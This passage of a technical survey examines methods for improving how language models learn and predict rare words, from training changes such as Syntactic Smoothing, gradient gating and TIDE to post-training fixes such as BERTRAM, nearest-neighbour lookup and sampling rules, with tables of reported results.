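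Syntactic Smoothing gives the shared credit mainly to words of the same grammatical kind. Before training, a program labels every word in the corpus with one of 12 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Each subword token takes the label of the word it belongs to, so every token has 12 counts, one for each label. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine similarity of their counts. "The" is almost always a determiner and resembles few other tokens, while "blind" can be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb and resembles more than half the vocabulary.

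The training target is then:

target for the correct token = 1 − α

target for another token = α × its similarity to the correct token / the sum of all such similarities

The team sharpens the differences in similarity, so a token with a similarity of 1 gets about 55 times as much credit as one with 0.9. Whenever a verb occurs in the text, rare verbs also get a little credit, so the model can learn that they are verbs from many sentences that don't contain them.

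In some versions, the smoothing fades to zero by the end of training. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training method | α | Frequency-bias score | BLiMP accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 9.8 | 71.4% | 69.6% |
| Label smoothing | 0.2 | 5.5 | 73.2% | 70.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.5 | 2.7 | 73.0% | 69.0% |
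| Syntactic Smoothing | 0.2 | 2.9 | 73.2% | 69.7% |
| Syntactic Smoothing | 0.5 | −0.2 | 72.1% | 67.2% |
| Syntactic Smoothing, fading | 0.2 to 0 | 7.4 | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| Syntactic Smoothing, fading | 0.5 to 0 | 5.7 | 72.3% | 68.2% |
| Syntactic Smoothing, fading | 0.8 to 0 | 5.2 | 72.2% | 67.7% |

Syntactic Smoothing with α at 0.5 removes the bias almost entirely, but ordinary label smoothing already reduces it to 2.7. Syntactic Smoothing's further reduction comes with lower accuracy on both BLiMP and MNLI.

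If accuracy on all other BLiMP pairs stayed the same, a rough calculation suggests that Syntactic Smoothing gained about 6 points on pairs where frequency favours the wrong sentence and lost about 4 on pairs where it favours the right one. On the same assumption, label smoothing also gained about 6 points on the harder pairs but lost only about 1 on the easier ones. Much of the final drop in bias to zero may therefore come from lower accuracy on the easier pairs.

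Fading out the smoothing brings much of the bias back, which suggests that the lower score depends largely on the smoothed probabilities. The fading versions still end below 9.8, however, so they keep some of the benefit.

Twelve parts of speech are also too few for many grammatical distinctions. "Known" and "replied" both count as verbs, and the label does not show which of them can be passive. White and Arase found that big models had their largest losses for rare words on this kind of fact about individual words.

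The result also depends on how the team measures similarity. With a different measure based on the same 12 labels, the score at α = 0.5 changed from −0.2 to 3.6, which is no better than label smoothing.

The team also measured anisotropy in the model's vectors for words in context. It tended to rise and fall with the frequency-bias score during the second half of training, with a correlation of 0.73. But the version with the lowest anisotropy (31.0, compared with 51.3 for ordinary training) still had a bias score of 5.2. Spreading the vectors out is evidently not enough to remove the preference for common words.

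All these experiments used one small masked model with about 13 million parameters, trained on English. They tested which of two sentences the model scores higher, not how well it predicts rare words. With α at 0.5, the training target gives a word a probability of only 0.5 even when that word is certain, so the method worsens calibration.

### Mixing rare and common vectors

FRAGE is designed to remove frequency information from word vectors. Gong and colleagues noticed that the nearest neighbours of rare words were mostly other rare words with unrelated meanings. In one set of vectors, the neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" was far away.

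They added a small classifier that looks at a word's vector and guesses whether the word is among the most common 20% of the vocabulary. The classifier learns to guess correctly, while the language model learns to predict text and to make the classifier fail:

language model's objective = prediction loss − 0.1 × classifier's loss

If the classifier can no longer tell the groups apart, rare and common words must occupy the same region.

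The correlation between word-vector similarity and human ratings rose from 0.527 to 0.581 on a test of rare words. The gains were about half as large on two tests with more ordinary words. For an LSTM language model, perplexity fell from 57.3 to 56.1 on a collection of news text and from 65.8 to 63.4 on Wikipedia articles with a larger vocabulary. BLEU rose by between 0.7 and 1.1 points in three translation experiments.

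Gong and colleagues did not report perplexity by frequency band, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rare words. The method also conflicts with later evidence that models need to store word frequency in the output layer. GPT-2 has no bias parameters that could store frequency instead, so removing it from the output vectors would interfere with the vector *c*.

### Weakening the push away from other contexts

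*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* identifies which part of training harms rare tokens by separating two effects on their vectors, the push away from common tokens' contexts and the push away from other rare tokens' contexts. The team trained small models on the WikiText-103 articles and blocked one or both pushes. With ordinary training, perplexity on the least frequent 20% of the vocabulary was 814. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens' contexts lowered it to 645, and blocking the push from common tokens' contexts lowered it to roughly a tenth of that. Freezing the rare tokens' vectors completely raised it to 3,018, because the vectors could not learn from their own occurrences either.

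Adaptive gradient gating weakens the harmful push without removing it. The method counts how often each entry has occurred over the previous *K* training steps, where *K* is one pass through the text. For an entry below a chosen limit, it multiplies the push from common entries' contexts by:

gate = occurrences in the last K steps / K

An entry that occurs once every 100 steps has a gate of 0.01, which removes 99% of this push. A similar gate reduces the push on the very rarest entries from the contexts of moderately rare ones. The gradient for the rest of the network is unchanged.

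The main test used a 24-layer model with the GPT-2 medium design, trained from scratch on WikiText-103. The table also shows how many different entries were the model's first guess at least once in the test.

| Group | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, gated | Different first guesses, ordinary | Different first guesses, gated | Different entries in the human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 13.30 | 13.35 | 9,107 | 9,105 | 10,844 |
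| Middling | 146.47 | 146.44 | 3,945 | 4,287 | 7,146 |
| Rare | 438.67 | 75.39 | 91 | 345 | 300 |
| All | 15.51 | 15.51 | 13,143 | 13,737 | 18,920 |

The typical probability of a correct rare entry rose almost sixfold, the largest improvement on rare entries in any of these studies. Overall perplexity did not change, and predictions of common entries became only very slightly worse.

But the model may not be much better at predicting where rare entries belong. In ordinary training, the downward push keeps an entry's average probability in line with its frequency. Removing most of that push lets the probability settle higher, unless the rest of the network compensates. The gated model's first guesses included 345 different rare entries, while the test text contained only 300, so at least 45 of the guessed entries never appeared there.

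A uniform increase could produce the same perplexities. Suppose the rare entries had a combined probability of 0.08% on average, and the model multiplied each entry's probability by 5.8 in every context. Their total would rise to about 0.46%, and the perplexity of common entries would rise by about 0.4%, from 13.30 to 13.35. Comparing average predicted probabilities with actual frequencies would show how much of the gain comes from such an increase, but the team measured only perplexity, the variety of guesses and how evenly the vectors spread.

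Other results suggest that the vectors improved. The correlation between vector similarity and human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.36 for rare words and from 0.34 to 0.55 on a larger, more general set. A uniform increase in rare entries' probabilities would not produce this improvement. The BLEU score for English-to-German translation also rose, from 27.30 to 28.70, compared with 28.36 for FRAGE on the same test.

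### Hiding rare words more often

Hiding rare words more often during training also gives a masked model more practice at predicting them. If a word occurs ten times in the text, hiding each occurrence with 60% probability instead of 15% would cut the chance that a pass through the text never hides the word from about 20% to about 0.01%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Sampling for Masked Language Modeling*, tried two ways of choosing the words to hide. The frequency-based version gives each token a weight of

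weight = 1 / √(count in the training text)

and treats any count below 10 as 10, because extremely rare tokens are often noise. Within a sentence, a token with a count of 100 is ten times as likely to become a target as one with a count of 10,000. The dynamic version uses the model's most recent loss on the token:

weight = exp(loss / 0.2)

An increase of 1 in the loss multiplies this weight by about 148, so the method concentrates strongly on tokens the model predicts badly.

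Choosing targets by frequency implicitly weights them. If rare words fill the gaps more often than they fill ordinary positions, the model learns to assign them higher probabilities in gaps. These probabilities may be right for the training gaps but too high for a gap in a random position.

Zhang and colleagues continued training BERT on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and compared the result with a control that used random masking on the same text. They measured how well the models' sentence vectors matched human similarity ratings and how well the models did on eight language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning.

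| Model | Sentence similarity | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| More training, random masking | 57.7 | 82.3 |
| More training, frequency-based masking | 59.2 | not given |
| More training, dynamic masking | 63.2 | 83.2 |

The dynamic version did best, although it does not use frequency directly. Rare tokens often have a high loss, but so do common words in unpredictable places. Neither test measures how well the model predicts rare words. The vectors hardly changed in the intended way, with common tokens making up 15.6% of rare tokens' nearest neighbours, compared with 14.9% in the control. Training took 20 hours instead of 11, though Zhang and colleagues expect better programming to reduce this.

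*Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (2025) extends the idea to masked diffusion models. The method ranks the tokens in a passage by frequency and turns the ranks into weights, so a token that is a million times rarer than another does not get an extreme weight. It then rescales the weights so the overall share of hidden tokens stays the same. It strengthens the preference for rare tokens as training goes on, the opposite of the fading used in Syntactic Smoothing.

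### A test with a billion parameters

The largest test with results by frequency changes the model's design as well as its training. In an ordinary transformer, each token's input vector enters once, at the bottom of the network. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, add several more tables of vectors, each with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Every layer adds a mixture of the current token's vectors from these tables to its result:

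layer's new output = ordinary output + Σₖ aₖ × (the token's vector in table k)

A small component in each layer sets the shares aₖ based on the context. It can also give some or all of the weight to an empty table, which adds nothing.

Adding extra tables of token vectors is meant to help the model learn rare tokens. In 200 billion tokens of training text, a token as rare as the rarest in WikiText-103 would appear about 1,660 times, while the most common tokens appear more than a billion times. With eight extra tables, each occurrence of a token updates eight more vectors for it.

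Jaiswal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, with and without the eight tables, and measured the loss on new text in ten bands of token frequency. The tables lowered the loss by 0.704 in the rarest band and by 0.068 in the most common. The typical probability of a correct token therefore doubled in the rarest band and rose by 7% in the most common.

The loss fell in every band, so moving probability from common tokens to rare ones cannot explain the result. The model must have become better at predicting text, which makes this stronger evidence of learning than an improvement from weighting.

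The explanation is less certain, because the extra tables describe the token a model has just read, not the one it has to predict. They could help with rare words indirectly, for example by making it easier to continue a name from its first piece. Consistent with this, the model used the extra tables more for rare tokens in the last layer, where the empty table received 53% of the weight for the rarest tokens and 89% for the most common.

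The new design also has many more parameters than the original model. Jaiswal and colleagues report that 24 tables take up 3.15 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per number, which implies that eight tables hold about 2.1 billion numbers, twice the size of the original model. The tables add little computation because the model only looks up vectors in them, and a computer can store them on disk instead of in graphics memory. Still, part of the gain may come from extra capacity that another design could use equally well.

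With two tables, the improvement on rare tokens was about 55% as large as with 24. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 63.0% with eight tables and to 63.7% with 24. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 67.2% to 68.3% with eight tables, so the tables still improve overall accuracy at that size.

### How the methods compare

Only the results for gradient gating and TIDE measure how well a language model predicts rare tokens. The other gains in the table are on related tests, such as sentence choice or word similarity.

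| Method | What it changes | Gain on rare words | Cost | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-frequency weights | Weight of each word's loss | Not measured separately | BLEU falls by 1.3 to 2.1 points | Translation models |
| TF-IDF weights | Weight of each token's loss | Not measured separately | Question-answering accuracy falls by 0.3 to 1.4 points | Fine-tuning, 1.1 to 13 billion parameters |
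| Logit adjustment | Scores during training | 26.1% accuracy on rare image classes, against 18.2% with balanced sampling | 1.9 points on common classes | Image classifiers |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | Training target | Bias score falls from 9.8 to 2.7 | Calibration; 0.6 points on MNLI | 13 million parameters, 10 million words |
| Syntactic Smoothing, α = 0.5 | Training target | Bias score falls from 9.8 to −0.2 | Calibration; 2.4 points on MNLI | 13 million parameters, 10 million words |
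| FRAGE | Word vectors | Rare-word similarity rises from 0.527 to 0.581 | An extra classifier to train | LSTMs with 24 to 35 million parameters; translation models |
| Gradient gating | Updates to rare entries' vectors | Perplexity falls from 439 to 75 | Common entries' perplexity rises by 0.4%; possible over-prediction | 24-layer GPT-2-type model, 103 million words |
| Dynamic masking | Which tokens training hides | Not measured directly | Training takes 20 hours instead of 11 | BERT, over 100 million further tokens |
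| TIDE, eight tables | Extra vectors for every token | Loss falls by 0.70 in the rarest band | About 2.1 billion more stored numbers | 1 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |

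## What helps rare words after training?

Most developers work with models that someone else trained, so they cannot use most of the methods in the previous section. They can still give a trained model better vectors for rare words, let it draw on stored text, or change how a program picks words from its probabilities. Better vectors have clearly helped BERT use rare words in its input. Stored text lowers the average loss, but common words seem to gain the most. Picking words differently changes how many rare words appear in generated text but does not improve the predictions.

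### Completing statements about rare words

BERT's most probable completions of "A lime is a ___" are "lime", "lemon" and "fruit". For "A kumquat is a ___", they are "noun", "horse" and "dog". In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2019) used facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, to build a test of such statements called WNLaMPro. The missing word is the given word's opposite, its category, another member of the same category, or, if the given word is misspelled, its correct spelling.

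WNLaMPro groups its statements by how often the word being tested, such as "kumquat", occurs in a Wikipedia collection of nearly a billion words. Rare words occur fewer than 10 times, medium ones 10 to 99 times, and frequent ones at least 100 times. The answers are always single entries in BERT's vocabulary, so only the word in the input is rare. WNLaMPro therefore measures how well BERT uses a rare word in the input, not how much probability it gives to rare words as answers.

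The score is the mean reciprocal rank:

score = average of 1 / (rank of the best-placed correct answer)

A correct answer in first place scores 1, one in fifth place scores 0.2, and one below the hundredth place scores 0. Each statement has several phrasings, and only the highest-scoring one counts, so an awkward phrasing has little effect on the score.

### A vector from spelling and context

BERT splits "unicycle" into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle", which hides both "uni" and "cycle". Attentive mimicking, which Schick and Schütze (2019) introduced in *Attentive Mimicking* for older kinds of word vectors, replaces such pieces with one new vector. It works in three steps:

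1. Average the learned vectors of all the short letter sequences in the word. The sequences overlap, so no single way of splitting the word matters much.
2. Average the vectors of the words in each sentence that contains the word, then average the sentences. Sentences that resemble each other get more weight. If two sentences about lingonberries mention jam and a third is an alphabetical list, the two about jam count for more.
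3. Combine the two results:

new vector = α × A × (context vector) + (1 − α) × (spelling vector)

Here *A* is a learned matrix, and α is a share between 0 and 1 that depends on both vectors.

The method learns these steps by trying to reproduce the existing vectors of words that occur at least 100 times. BERT has no single vector for a word that it splits into pieces, so Schick and Schütze had to find one for each split word in this training set. They searched for the vector that could replace the pieces with the least change to BERT's internal numbers for the surrounding words.

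The table gives the scores of the smaller BERT model before and after they added the new vectors.

| Missing word | Rare | Medium | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.149 → 0.449 | 0.089 → 0.511 | 0.390 → 0.482 |
| Category | 0.276 → 0.300 | 0.327 → 0.343 | 0.416 → 0.377 |
| Member of the same category | 0.147 → 0.213 | 0.177 → 0.213 | 0.294 → 0.262 |
| Correct spelling | 0.020 → 0.254 | not tested | not tested |

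Much of the improvement probably comes from spelling. The largest gains are on opposites and misspellings, where the answer often looks like the input word, as with "unaccessible" and "accessible". In a separate comparison on development data, the overall score was 0.258 with both spelling and sentences, 0.227 with spelling alone and 0.138 with sentences alone. The result for opposites is also based on only about 40 rare words.

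For frequent words, the new vectors made two of the three scores worse. Schick and Schütze built these vectors from less than a third as much text as BERT was originally trained on. They suggest replacing only the vectors of rare words.

Their next method, *BERTRAM* (Schick and Schütze, 2019), uses BERT itself to process the sentences. It puts the spelling vector and a colon in front of a sentence, like the headword of a dictionary entry, and hides the word in the sentence. A learned adjustment then turns BERT's output at the hidden position into the new vector. When a word has several sentences, the method again takes a weighted average.

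| Model | Score, rare words | Score, medium words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.112 | 0.234 |
| BERT large | 0.143 | 0.264 |
| BERT base with attentive mimicking | 0.251 | 0.267 |
| BERT base with BERTRAM | 0.269 | 0.367 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.270 | 0.275 |
| RoBERTa large with BERTRAM | 0.306 | 0.323 |

BERTRAM improves on attentive mimicking mainly for words of medium frequency, which have more sentences to learn from. On rare words, RoBERTa large on its own does as well as BERT base with BERTRAM. A larger model trained on about ten times as much text evidently has less need for the vectors BERTRAM adds.

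Schick and Schütze also replaced important words in ordinary classification tests with rare synonyms or misspellings. After the change, one sentence called a Japanese actor a "nipponese histrion". With BERTRAM, BERT's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 56.4% on MNLI and from 49.3% to 65.7% on sorting encyclopedia entries by topic. BERT improved on words of every frequency up to 1,000 occurrences, and RoBERTa on those with fewer than 500. The gain on unaltered text would be much smaller, because Schick and Schütze kept only sentences that BERT classified correctly before the change and incorrectly when the important words were hidden.

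The main drawback is the computation needed for training. One practice word with 20 sentences takes as much computation as 20 ordinary training examples, so Schick and Schütze trained the spelling and context parts separately before combining them. The benefit is also limited to the input. A better vector for "lingonberry" helps BERT process a sentence about lingonberries, but it does not help BERT predict the word.

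### Adding entries to recent models

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that large autoregressive models already combine the pieces of a word internally into a representation of the whole word at its last piece, even if the word has no vocabulary entry.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how this happens in twelve models. They split words that have their own vocabulary entries into pieces, then compared the models' internal numbers at the last piece with those for the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, "po" plus "or" produced nearly the same numbers as "poor" (cosine similarity 0.91), but "err" plus "or" reached only 0.48 with "error".

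They then copied parts of the computation from successful splits into failed ones that ended in the same piece. Copying the output of one early attention layer moved the numbers 53% of the way towards those for the successful word. In pairs that shared their first piece instead, copying the output of the feed-forward layer after it had the same effect. Attention therefore passes a signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward layer combines that signal with the last piece's own vector.

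When a model fails to combine a word's pieces, its predictions for what comes next change. If it receives "advanced" as "advance" plus "d", the likely continuations include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word. The model's first guess for the next token was the same as after the whole word 78% of the time for the best-matching fifth of splits, but only 24% of the time for the worst fifth. The method needs a whole-word entry for comparison, so it cannot test the rare words that a model always receives in pieces.

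Once a model can assemble a word from its pieces, a developer can store the result as a new vocabulary entry. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, did this with a method much like the one Schick and Schütze used to find single vectors for split words. They adjusted each new input vector until the model's internal numbers for the following text matched those it had produced with the original pieces. Processing 2,500 words, with up to 25 short passages for each, took less than 10 minutes on one graphics processor.

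They added common medical words to eight models and tested them on medical questions. The results are averages over the eight models.

| Input for the medical words | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| Original pieces | 66.5% |
| New entry, trained to match the pieces | 64.6% |
| New entry, average of the pieces' vectors | 60.8% |

The new entries shortened the text by 7% to 10% but left the models slightly less accurate. This is unsurprising, because the training only teaches a model to imitate what it already does with the pieces. The model needs a separate step to learn to predict the new word, because the original model has no output for that entry to imitate. Lesci and colleagues found that strings with their own entries get more probability, but they studied entries present from the start of training, so the finding may not apply to entries that developers add later.

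Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, add vocabulary entries to reduce the number of tokens needed in languages that existing vocabularies split very finely. Odia, for example, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. In the method they build on, a word qualifies for an entry if the model can repeat it from its internal numbers alone. Their method, FragMend, applies the same test to parts of words. It reduced the number of tokens further in every language they tried. The loss of accuracy was usually small, but it was larger in languages the model did not officially support.

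This rule is a poor fit for rare words because it leaves out the words that a model cannot assemble, which need the most help. Mehta and colleagues also point out that adding rare words does little to shorten text, so there is no reason to favour them in a method designed for efficiency.

### Looking up similar contexts

The nearest-neighbour language model takes another approach and keeps the text itself. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model once over a collection of text. For each position, they stored the model's internal numbers for the context together with the word that came next. To make a prediction, a program finds the stored contexts closest to the current one, typically 1,024 of them, and gives closer ones more weight:

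P_lookup(word) = sum of exp(−distance) over neighbours followed by the word / sum of exp(−distance) over all neighbours

It then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

P(word) = λ × P_lookup(word) + (1 − λ) × P_model(word)

Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, "cat" 0.3 and "poodle" 0.1, and the program finds three neighbours. The nearest is at a distance of 1 and has "poodle" as its next word. The other two are at a distance of 2 and have "dog". Their weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so the lookup gives "poodle" a probability of 0.58 and "dog" 0.42. With λ at 0.25, the final probabilities are 0.56 for "dog", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.22 for "poodle". If no neighbour had "poodle" as its next word, the probability of "poodle" would fall from 0.1 to 0.075.

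On WikiText-103, the lookup reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. A model trained on 100 million tokens and given 3 billion tokens to look up did better than one trained on all 3 billion (a perplexity of 13.73 against 15.17).

This method requires extra storage and time. Even at 64 bytes per context, the 103 million contexts from WikiText-103 take up about 6.6 gigabytes, and a larger collection needs proportionally more. Processing the validation text of about 250,000 words took 25 minutes.

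#### Do rare words gain?

Khandelwal and colleagues looked at cases where the lookup helped most and found many names, facts and near-copies of training sentences. They concluded that the lookup is particularly useful for rare patterns. But these cases were selected because the lookup helped, so they don't show how it affects rare words on average.

In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested nearest-neighbor lookup with GPT-2 XL. They redivided WikiText-103 so that the test text contained more rare tokens. The lookup improved perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68. But for tokens with fewer than about 100,000 stored occurrences, it gave the correct token a lower average probability than GPT-2 did. The gap was largest for tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences.

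| Correct token | Stored occurrences | Average probability, lookup | Average probability, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 |

One reason is that at most six of the 1,024 neighbours can have "FreeBSD" as their next word, so if all neighbours counted equally, the lookup could give it a probability of no more than 0.6%. For tokens with fewer than 10 stored occurrences, the search found no correct neighbour in more than half of cases. Nishida and colleagues also found that the stored contexts of rare tokens are more scattered and mixed in with those of other tokens, and that compression distorts them more.

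Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that these averages do not show whether the loss on rare words rises. Suppose a rare word occurs twice, the model assigns it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and the lookup assigns it 0.1 both times. Mixing the two lowers the average probability from 0.25 to 0.21. But it also raises the second probability from 0.001 to 0.026, and the average loss falls from 3.8 to 2.3. Measuring the loss for each frequency band would be a better test.

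The same asymmetry explains a result in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023). The lookup raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases, yet perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6. With λ at 0.25, a token can lose at most a quarter of its probability but can gain many times that amount. The generated text did not improve, however. Three professional editors and teachers compared 45 pairs of passages and preferred the version without lookup 51% of the time.

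### Supplying a definition

A one-line dictionary definition can explain a rare word that a handful of scattered sentences may never make clear. *Dict-BERT* (2021) uses a dictionary in pre-training, so it requires a new round of training. With a finished model, a program could instead add the definition to the input, for instance by putting "lingonberry: a small red berry" before a sentence that contains the word. *LongTail-Swap* found a gain of about 5 points from adding an example sentence, which suggests that adding a definition could help with the rarest words, though a definition is a different kind of text.

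Adding dictionary definitions makes the input longer, and the program has to choose the right sense of words that have several. Dictionaries also leave out most names and many new technical terms. And a word has to be known before the program can look it up, so a definition can help a model interpret "lingonberry" but not predict it in a gap.

### Choosing words from the same probabilities

The rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities has a large effect on rare words. In the invented example below, top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable words. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

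| Word | Plain sampling (model's probabilities) | Always the top guess | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50% | 100% | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| cat | 25% | 0% | 27.8% | 25.8% |
| horse | 15% | 0% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| poodle | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7.2% |
| whippet | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Always taking the top guess produces only "dog". Plain sampling produces "whippet" 3% of the time, as the model predicts, while both shortened lists remove it.

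These methods keep or cut a word based on its probability in context, not its overall frequency. If the context made "whippet" 60% likely, they would all keep it. But a rare word usually has a low probability even where it fits, so cutting the least probable words affects rare words most. Top-p adapts better than top-k when many words are plausible. If 1,000 names were equally likely, top-k with *k* at 40 would keep 40 of them, and top-p with *p* at 0.95 would keep 950.

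Removing improbable words helps prevent sampling mistakes. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) explains that softmax gives every vocabulary entry some probability, however unsuitable the entry is. If 40,000 unsuitable entries each had a probability of one in a million, plain sampling would choose one of them 4% of the time. In a 100-token passage, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 98%.

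Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding every token below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is possible in the true language. A threshold can also discard rare words that fit well, so they developed a method that can identify some valid tokens without one.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) describes earlier findings that dialogue systems use common words more often and rare words less often than people do. Either the models' probabilities or the method for choosing words from them could cause this.

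Plain sampling avoids that ambiguity because it follows the model's probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that plain sampling came closest to the distribution of words in human text and slightly overused rare words, while sampling at a lower temperature avoided them. This is some evidence that the model doesn't generally give rare words too little probability. However, the model was continuing its own text, where early mistakes can change what follows.

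These sampling methods don't change the model's probabilities, whereas weakening the vector *c* in GPT-2's output layer does. If the real next word is "whippet", the model assigns it a probability of 3% and has a loss of 3.5 whichever sampling method the program uses.
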